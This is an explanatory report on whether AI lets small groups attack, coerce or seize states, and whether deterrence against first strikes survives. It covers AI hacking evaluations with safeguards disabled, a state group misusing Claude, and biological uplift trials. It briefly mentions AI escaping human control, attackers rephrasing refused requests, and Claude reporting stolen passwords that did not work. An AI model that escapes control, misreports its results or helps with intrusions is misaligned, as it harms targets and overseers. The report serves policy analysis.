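# Does AI let small groups undermine states, and can the incentives against striking first be preserved?

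## What are the two questions, and what does a reader need to know first?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change who can use large-scale violence and when states choose to use it. Terrorists, criminals, companies or factions inside a government might gain enough power from AI to harm a state, coerce it or take it over. A state might also see more advantage in striking first, either at a rival's nuclear forces or at the laboratories and data centres where the rival builds AI. These possibilities are connected in two ways. The threat of retaliation, which does much to keep states from attacking one another, works poorly against small groups. And once AI has spread widely, a first strike can destroy little of it.

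States have never had a monopoly on violence, as the attacks of September 11, 2001 showed, but they have come close to a monopoly on its most destructive forms, largely for practical reasons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4 per cent of US GDP. The project also needed uranium, and states that secured the uranium could limit who else got a bomb. Chemical and biological weapons need no such rare material. But a group that learns to make an agent must still manufacture and deliver it at scale, which is hard and easier for the authorities to detect, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, argues in the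 same collection that a capable AI system could substitute for much of the skilled labour and costly research that small groups have lacked.

### Deterrence

Deterring people means keeping them from doing something they might want to do. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 study by the American research organisation RAND, describes two ways of deterring an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, as when a state keeps enough troops on a frontier to repel an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens to make the attacker suffer afterwards even if the attack succeeds, for instance by bombing its cities. Most states rely on a mixture of the two.

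Some classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive than punishment. An attacker can see the defender's troops, but has to guess whether the defender would carry out a threat of punishment, since doing so might widen the war. Nuclear weapons partly overcome this problem, because even a small chance of losing several cities matters greatly to an attacker.

To punish an attack, the victim must also establish who carried it out, which is called attribution, and the culprit must have something the victim can hit. For denial to work, the attacker must lose something by trying, as Karl Mueller of RAND sets out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. Armies are expensive to lose, so poor odds discourage invasions. Suppose instead that an attempt to break into a company's computers costs $100, works one time in a thousand and brings in $1 million when it works. Each attempt then brings in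 $1,000 on average, and a defence that halves the odds of success still leaves the attacker with an average of $500 for every $100 spent.

Whatever the method, a threat that should be strong enough to deter an attack can still fail, because the attacker compares attacking with its other options, such as waiting, and those may look worse. According to *What Deters and Why*, Soviet leaders invaded Afghanistan in 1979 mainly because they feared losing a client state, and that fear led them to play down the risks of invading.

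### Preemptive and preventive attack

RAND's *Striking First* (2006) distinguishes two ways that fear of waiting can lead a state to attack. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack and would rather strike first. It attacks preventively when it faces no immediate attack but expects the enemy to grow stronger and would rather fight now than later.

Israel supplied the standard examples of preemption and prevention. In June 1967, expecting a coordinated assault by its neighbours, it preemptively destroyed much of the Arab air forces in a surprise attack that began the Six-Day War. In 1981, its aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear facility in Iraq. This attack was preventive because Iraq was not about to strike, but might have become dangerous years later with a nuclear weapon. The case is less clear-cut than 1967, because Israel also believed it would soon lose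 its chance to destroy the facility. Preemptive wars are very rare, and RAND calls 1967 arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. Preventive wars are also infrequent, but far more common than preemptive ones.

A government considering preemption must decide under intense time pressure whether the preparations it can see mean the enemy has committed itself to attack. A government considering prevention must forecast what a rival will be able to do, which involves much more guesswork. Under international law, a truly preemptive attack counts as self-defence, but a preventive one usually does not.

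Writers on AI often use "preemption" for both preemptive and preventive attacks. Brundage, for example, warns of a "preemptive war" in which a state attacks to stop another from achieving AI capabilities it considers an intolerable future threat. Under the older definitions, that is a preventive war. An earlier example of the loose usage is the 2002 US National Security Strategy, which stretched "preemption" to cover strikes on threats that had not yet fully formed. The American and British governments then called the invasion of Iraq preemptive. Mueller keeps to "preventive" when discussing attacks on AI projects, as do Hendrycks and colleagues.

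The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A state that fears an imminent blow can wait if its forces would survive it. Survivable forces help less if the state fears a rival's growth, particularly if it thinks that growth will one day put those forces at risk. Such a state wants a promise that the rival will not exploit its strength later, but the rival has no obvious way to make that promise believable (the commitment problem).

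### Forces that can strike second

In the 1950s many commentators assumed that any nuclear arsenal, however small, would deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, wrote that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads and missiles and the United States had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even with the bombers spread over ten sites in very strong shelters, he put the chance of any one surviving a heavy missile attack at about one in a million. He argued that an attacker is deterred by "a capability to strike second", meaning weapons that would survive the attack and could still be used to retaliate.

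Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for such a force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A weapon must clear every hurdle, so the chances of clearing each one multiply. If a weapon has an 80 per cent chance at each of the five that arise in wartime (round figures, chosen only for illustration), about 33 weapons in 100 destroy their targets. If the attacker cuts the chance of survival to 10 per cent and changes nothing else, the figure falls to about 4. An attacker can therefore concentrate on the hurdle where the force is weakest, and a count of warheads is a poor guide to whether a country can retaliate.

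A force that clears the hurdles removes most of the reward for striking first, because the attacker would still suffer terrible damage. It also gives its owner less reason to launch in haste. A government whose missiles would not survive an attack has a reason to launch them at the first alarm, and its enemy, knowing this, has a reason to strike even sooner. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), writing when this way of thinking was new, described the aim of arms control as retaliatory forces that are more secure, less dependent on a quick launch to escape destruction, and less able to gain from a surprise attack. On this view, some weapons make peace more secure, and a disarmament treaty that left each side with a few vulnerable missiles could make war more likely.

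Two nuclear-armed states can each destroy the other's cities without first defeating its army, and neither can reliably prevent it. Scholars call this the nuclear revolution. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, 2 per cent of China's and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. War between nuclear states is still possible. Fearon compares it to an auction, won by the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear escalation, whereas earlier wars were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side could expect to win.

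### What counts as a small group, and as undermining a state

In this report, "small group" means any group far smaller than a state. Four kinds matter, and AI would help each in a different way.

- **Violent or criminal outsiders.** Brundage names terrorist organisations, extremist groups, sophisticated criminal enterprises and well-resourced individuals. They usually lack expertise, equipment and money, so AI matters to them mainly as a substitute for skilled people.
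- **Proxies of states.** Fearon writes of groups "ambiguously connected with states". A proxy may enjoy a government's money and shelter while the government denies any part in what it does, which makes attribution harder.
- **Companies.** They have lawful access to staff, capital and computing power, and some of them build the AI. They also have offices, bank accounts and executives within reach of the law. Mueller allows for the possibility that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals.
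- **Factions inside a government.** Here the group already holds part of the state. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that a head of state, military officials or the leaders of an AI project could build an AI workforce loyal to one person. A faction of this kind would need fewer human officials and soldiers to go along with it.

"Undermine" covers three degrees of success. A group harms a state when it kills people, wrecks equipment or disrupts services, but the government still makes its own decisions. It coerces the state when the government gives something up to avoid further harm. It takes over the state when it controls the government.

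Coercing a government takes more than the ability to do harm, and holding power takes more still. A group with a dangerous pathogen can do harm, but to coerce a government with it, the group must convince the government that the threat is real and that giving in will end it. To hold power, the group also needs people or machines to collect taxes, command the police and keep the electricity on. An argument that AI lets a few people kill many therefore doesn't establish that they could rule.

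### Where the pairing comes from

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a list of five national security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would raise. Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The following month Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, explained the list to a US Senate subcommittee. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. The five problems are these:

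1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give whoever has it first a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot mount one in return.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for instance by favouring those who search for military forces over those who hide them. Mitre thinks the advantage may go to the countries that adopt the technology well, which need not be the ones that invent it.
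3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that takes an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon. Mitre adds that knowing how to build a weapon is different from building it, though other advances are making the building easier too.
4. **Artificial entities.** An AI system might escape human control and act for itself.
5. **Instability.** The race to AGI might bring on a war, even if the technology never delivers what governments expect of it, because they will act on what they believe their rivals can do.

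The question about small groups comes from the third problem on the list, and the question about striking first comes from the first and fifth, with the second as background. The list does not match the two questions exactly, because no item deals directly with a company or faction seizing power, and the fourth, about AI systems acting on their own, is a separate subject.

Fearon answered in September 2025 by ranking the problems. He considers wonder weapons and systemic shifts too unlikely to justify an all-out arms race or attacks on a rival's AI projects, because AGI probably cannot free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. If so, developing AGI first would not suddenly make a country much more able to conquer or coerce a nuclear-armed rival. He would give more attention to empowered nonexperts and, to some extent, to instability. He offers no considered view on artificial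 entities. He expects the greater danger to be that individuals and small groups will gain access to weapons of mass destruction and to what he calls "mass subversion", campaigns that spread distrust until governments and societies can no longer act together. He thinks this trend was under way before AGI and that AGI would make it worse.

Fearon presents his ranking as a judgement, and he uses the phrase "my guess" more than once. Its two halves rest on different kinds of reasoning. He bases the claim that nuclear retaliation will survive AGI on physics, complexity and the many countermeasures open to a threatened state. The claim that small groups will become more dangerous is a forecast about who gets access to what, and evidence on how much AI helps people with harmful tasks can support or weaken it.

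In the same collection, Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than how close it is or what it will do. If he is right, a war could start even if Fearon is correct about the weapons, because a government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might attack while it thought it still could. Fearon's argument would help prevent that war only if that government found it convincing.

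As of December 2026, private companies own the strongest AI. The leading public models come from three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released. The atomic bomb began as a state project, but some of the small groups whose power is in question had AI before states did. Mitre told the Senate in 2025 that the government's difficulty came partly from the technology "not being developed by government", and Brundage expected government agencies that wanted the most capable systems to get them mostly from the private sector.

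## Has AI given small groups a state's power to attack computer systems?

AI has given small groups much of the skill that breaking into a well-protected network used to require, but there is far less evidence that it lets them do lasting damage once inside. In tests during 2026, AI models took over simulated company networks without human help for a few hundred dollars. The known AI-assisted attacks on real organisations have mostly involved theft and disruption, and a state ran the best-documented campaign.

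### What a serious intrusion takes

An intruder first studies the target and finds a way in, perhaps through a stolen password or a software flaw. Once inside, the intruder looks for accounts with wider powers and moves from machine to machine towards whatever is valuable, trying not to set off alarms. The last step is to carry out the purpose of the operation, such as copying files, locking them for ransom or interfering with machinery. Such an operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+* by Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack.

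Criminals have long used bought passwords and deceptive emails to break into computer systems, so states were never the only ones who could get in. A large skilled team mattered more for finding unknown flaws and for moving through a hardened network, where each machine might need a different specialist. Sabotaging machinery also takes engineers who understand the pump or turbine being attacked.

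A model that excels at one stage of an attack may change little if the attacker must still hire people for the next. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed that evaluators examine every stage of an attack. Much of the testing in 2026 moved in that direction.

### What AI can do in tests

Researchers at RAND used the same hacking exercises in two studies. In these "capture the flag" exercises, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieves a hidden item. In the first study, people had up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots did not improve their performance by a statistically significant amount, and even participants with technical backgrounds found the harder exercises very difficult.

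Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a computer, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026). Using models publicly available in April 2026, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they stepped in mainly when a process stalled. They concluded that anyone who can install the tool could now do the same. That inference is reasonable, but it is based on the researchers' own runs and not on a test with a second group of novices.

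Each of these challenges is a small, self-contained problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models can link many steps together by building simulated networks for them to attack. The first one that any model completed was The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The company's network was weakly protected, and nobody was defending it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the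 model completed both networks in May.

The hardest network, Zero Energy, followed in December. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped to review its design. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the builders planted no way in, so the models had to find one and gain administrative control of the research systems.

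| Date (2026) | Simulated network | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
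| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Both OpenAI models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks. This kind of work used to require a team of specialists.

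Progress has also been speeding up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold increase each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

### How much the $168 result proves

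AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' safeguards switched off. In public use, a model refuses many hacking requests. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards against hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request, but a whole intrusion takes a long series of requests, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

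Those safeguards do nothing about other models that an attacker can run without them. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap piece of supporting software then closed the gap between Mythos and the rest. If that holds more widely, restricting the strongest model delays attackers less than a ranking of the models alone would suggest.

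Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. Alert defenders might have shut the models out during the many hours a run took, but real organisations do not always have them. In 2026 testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained deep control of the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial break-in, as The Hacker News reported in *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to show how often break-ins go undetected, but they show that some real networks are not much better watched than AISI's.

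A misconfigured router also made the test easier than AISI intended, because it let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines on the outside. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do from a favourable starting position than of whether it can break in from the open internet. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections, and the machines lacked the latest updates.

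Other differences between Zero Energy and a real network could have made the simulated attack easier or harder than a real one. The network was small and used no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. It also had no real users to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that accumulate in a large organisation, which probably made the attack harder. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who might do better with a model than the model does alone.

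The attack would be cheap even if these problems made it succeed much less often. If real defences cut the success rate to one run in a hundred, an attacker paying $168 a run would spend about $17,000 for each success, which a small criminal gang could afford. Mueller's argument about denial implies that poor odds discourage only those who lose something by failing. The estimate assumes that an attacker loses only the computing bill when an attempt fails, and that the defenders learn nothing from it.

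A model that succeeds on one simulated network may still fail against other systems. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built around real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is one generation older. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

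### What attackers have done with it

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The group broke into a small number of its targets and stole information. Some of the passwords Claude listed as stolen did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

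The campaign shows AI replacing labour, but the attacker had a state behind it, so it was not a small group in the relevant sense. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that the attackers used "the same boring old tools and techniques", but that the AI could try many approaches. Defenders usually rely on several imperfect layers of protection, expecting one layer to stop an intruder who gets past another. An attacker that can keep probing without tiring is more likely to get through them all. Even so, Lohn judged in April 2026 that the risk of AI greatly strengthening China's intrusions was "more hypothetical than realized".

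On 3 November 2026, experts had still not seen attacks rise in line with the number of software flaws companies were discovering, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The attackers were combining software made for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

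The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses these attackers exploited, and it thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, but they were noisy and easy to detect. The agency did not say how many of the attackers were small groups and how many were states. The FBI had found both criminals and state-sponsored groups using the most prominent tool, which was reportedly also used in a breach at the European Commission in October. NCSC officials expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

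Criminals and states already use some of the same tools, so it may become harder to tell which of them carried out an attack. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model take advantage of progress that a different model had made on the same system. Investigators who find traces of two intruders might struggle to tell which did what.

### From breaking in to undermining a state

A criminal group can disrupt a government without modern AI. In April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, a Russian-speaking group called Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry and then other public bodies, stealing files and locking computers. The ministry had to shut down its online tax and customs systems. Officials went back to paper, goods piled up at the borders, and some public employees were not paid correctly.

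Conti demanded $10 million, then raised its demand to $20 million and urged Costa Ricans to press their government to pay. It also said it meant to overthrow the government. President Carlos Alvarado refused to pay. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency when he took office in May and did not pay either. At the end of that month a second group, Hive, attacked the public health service, which took its digital records offline. The finance ministry restored its main tax and customs systems in June.

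The attack did serious harm, but it did not coerce the government or bring it down. Much of the damage was done before Conti made its demands, so paying could only have sped up the recovery, and Conti could not guarantee that it would not attack again. The police, the courts and the presidency all kept working. Conti could stop the state from using some of its computers, but it could not take over state functions such as collecting taxes or running the ports.

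Other victims do pay. Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast, paid criminals about $4.4 million in 2021 after an attack led it to shut its pipeline. Cyberattacks can therefore coerce organisations, at least when the ransom is small compared with the cost of staying closed. A political demand is harder to enforce, because a group that threatens a future attack must persuade the government that it has access to an important system, and revealing that access helps the government remove it.

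AI could still make another attack like the one on Costa Rica more likely. Conti had dozens of paid staff. If AI can do much of their work, a handful of people might manage an attack on that scale, and a group as large as Conti might attack many governments at once. Costa Rica recovered with help from abroad, which would be scarcer if twenty countries needed it in the same week. No recorded attack has tested this, but such attacks are a more plausible way to undermine a state than a single brilliant break-in.

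Attackers' goals also limit the damage. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. Most criminals want money, and they could get little from a government that can no longer function. But a terrorist group or a state's proxy might want the destruction itself.

Cyberattacks that destroy equipment have so far been the work of states. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and its makers needed detailed knowledge of how those machines ran. In December 2015, attackers linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but the power was back within hours.

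The Cooling Tower result of May 2026 suggests that AI may begin to supply some of the skill needed to attack industrial sites. In *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, the NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. But a real site has people who can respond. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers restored the electricity by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand.

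## Does AI put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups?

AI now gives people much better written advice about biological weapons than they could easily put together themselves, but nobody has publicly shown that it enables untrained people to make one. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the work than novices with only the internet. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back.

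### Why the debate centres on biology

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes large industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide, and states guard the material they have. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, so a clearer explanation from an AI makes building one only slightly easier. A group with excellent AI would still have to steal or buy the material.

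Chemical weapons avoid that problem, but a poison does not multiply, so a group that wants to kill many people must make a lot of it and spread it well. A contagious pathogen reproduces itself, so in principle a small amount could start an epidemic, and much of the equipment for handling it is ordinary in medical research. Lack of expertise is therefore a larger part of the obstacle, and AI can supply expertise. Not all biological agents are contagious in this way. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so an attacker has to produce and spread it in bulk.

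A contagious weapon is also a poor tool for coercion, because its owner cannot aim it or recall it. It suits people who want mass death for its own sake, and few groups have wanted that.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted weapons of mass destruction, and it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes the cult's biological programme as the most extensive non-state programme uncovered so far.

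The cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. Its members made botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and sprayed it from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament. Their methods were so crude that the toxin was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

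The cult then did better with chemicals. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the cult, explained the difference at the study's launch. He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

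Aum's biological attacks failed for several reasons, and AI would have helped with some more than others. According to the trade publication OODA Loop, the cult did not know that its anthrax strain was harmless, which a competent adviser, human or artificial, might have pointed out. The other problems were practical. Growing the bacteria took practised skill, the product had to be potent and made in quantity, and the sprayers kept clogging. An adviser can suggest remedies for these problems, but somebody still has to carry them out.

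Bleek also found that the cult kept trying despite repeated failures. A group that persists gains more from an AI adviser that can explain each failure than a group that gives up after the first.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) describes how Aum also explored nuclear weapons. The cult bought a remote sheep station in Australia and looked for uranium there, but it never came close to building a bomb. The sarin attack did not weaken the Japanese government's hold on power. Police raided the cult within days and arrested its leader that May.

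### What AI adds on paper

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the tools they had before. Researchers measure it in three main ways. The cheapest is a written test of whether a model, or a person using one, can answer hard questions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026).

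People with no biology background also do better on such tests when they have AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave written questions to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and computer-based tasks to 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds. They estimated that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the scores were low, at about 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it. The models scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

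A planning exercise is more demanding. Participants write out a whole procedure or plan, and experts look for errors that would make it fail. This can show whether someone can fit many steps together, but nobody carries out the plan, so the experts have to judge whether it would work. Exercises that RAND and OpenAI ran on earlier models found no statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic could not rule out serious uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it with stronger protections, according to its *System card* (2025).

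Anthropic has since published the most detailed results of this kind. In 2026 it gave the participants models with the safeguards removed.

| Date (2026) | Model | Participants with AI | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 PhD-level biologists, writing a procedure to recover a virus | 6 with internet only | Significantly better procedures, but none complete |
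| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 10 PhD-level biologists, planning a catastrophic attack | None reported | No plan both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 5 teams of three, planning a catastrophic attack | None reported | Critical gaps in every plan |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | 7 PhD chemists, planning a new chemical weapon | 3 with internet only | Moderate help; plans plausible on paper, but scaling up unsolved |

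In the virus exercise, Anthropic counted 18 possible mistakes that would each guarantee failure. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of them on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But people using the even older Opus 4.5 made only 5.6, though they had four days to finish instead of three. With ten or twelve people in each group, such differences are hard to interpret.

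The clearest sign of rapid progress is an exercise in which Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked each pair to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant-disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the pairs did it in 16 hours. Six pairs are too few to show how often this would happen, but the result suggests that AI can sometimes make up for a missing specialist, which is the kind of help a small group would want.

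Anthropic decided in June to treat Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It said it could not be fully confident of this, so the decision was partly a precaution. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, though it found this "a much less clear" judgement than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) keeps both conclusions for Mythos 5.1.

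The November model, Mythos 5.2, did not cross the second threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise with viruses that infect bacteria, in which no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but doubts that exercises like this will detect when a model does become dangerous enough.

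A company made these judgements about its own products, although outside experts did some of the grading. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed no comparable human trial from six other leading developers. AISI, a government body, reported in 2025 that models with tools could increasingly do parts of sensitive laboratory work themselves, such as designing workable procedures.

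### What AI adds in the laboratory

Laboratory trials test whether people can do the hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest such trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier trials had ten participants or fewer, or were short.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with misuse filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without a teacher in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy.

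The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

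The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no benefit, but it makes a fivefold or tenfold benefit very unlikely for those models and users. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance.

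The trial left out much of what a real group would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately, so participants didn't have to run the whole process from start to finish. They also didn't have to avoid the police, produce a large quantity or deliver a weapon. Forecasters seem to have allowed for these missing steps. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double.

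### Is the barrier knowledge or skill?

Before the trial, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. If they are right, lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, and AI has largely removed it. Sceptics answer that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down. The trial seemed to support the sceptics. Participants in both groups even rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single AI model.

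But "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor and weeks without one, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. More than half of the trial's internet-only group managed to grow cells, which supports their claim that people learn simple techniques quickly. But very few people finished the whole sequence, which is evidence against the idea that these skills are enough.

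In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the trial's records to find out why people using AI had failed. They looked at the DNA-assembly task, for which participants first had to choose the right pieces and method. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people with AI had tried a combination that could work, and 41 per cent of those 29 succeeded. The original count had suggested that 56 had chosen the right pieces and only 12 of them had succeeded. That implied a success rate about half as high, and made clumsy laboratory work look like the main problem.

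The models had often given wrong advice about this choice, which requires knowledge but no manual skill. If all 60 people who requested materials had started from a workable design and succeeded at the same 41 per cent rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who avoided the wrong designs may also have been better at the laboratory work. Even so, better advice alone might have made a large difference.

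Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They think a new trial might find more uplift. Until someone runs one, the laboratory evidence supports the view that poor advice accounted for part of the novices' failure in 2025 and lack of practice probably accounted for much of the rest. The 2025 trial mostly left out logistics, so it provides little evidence about them.

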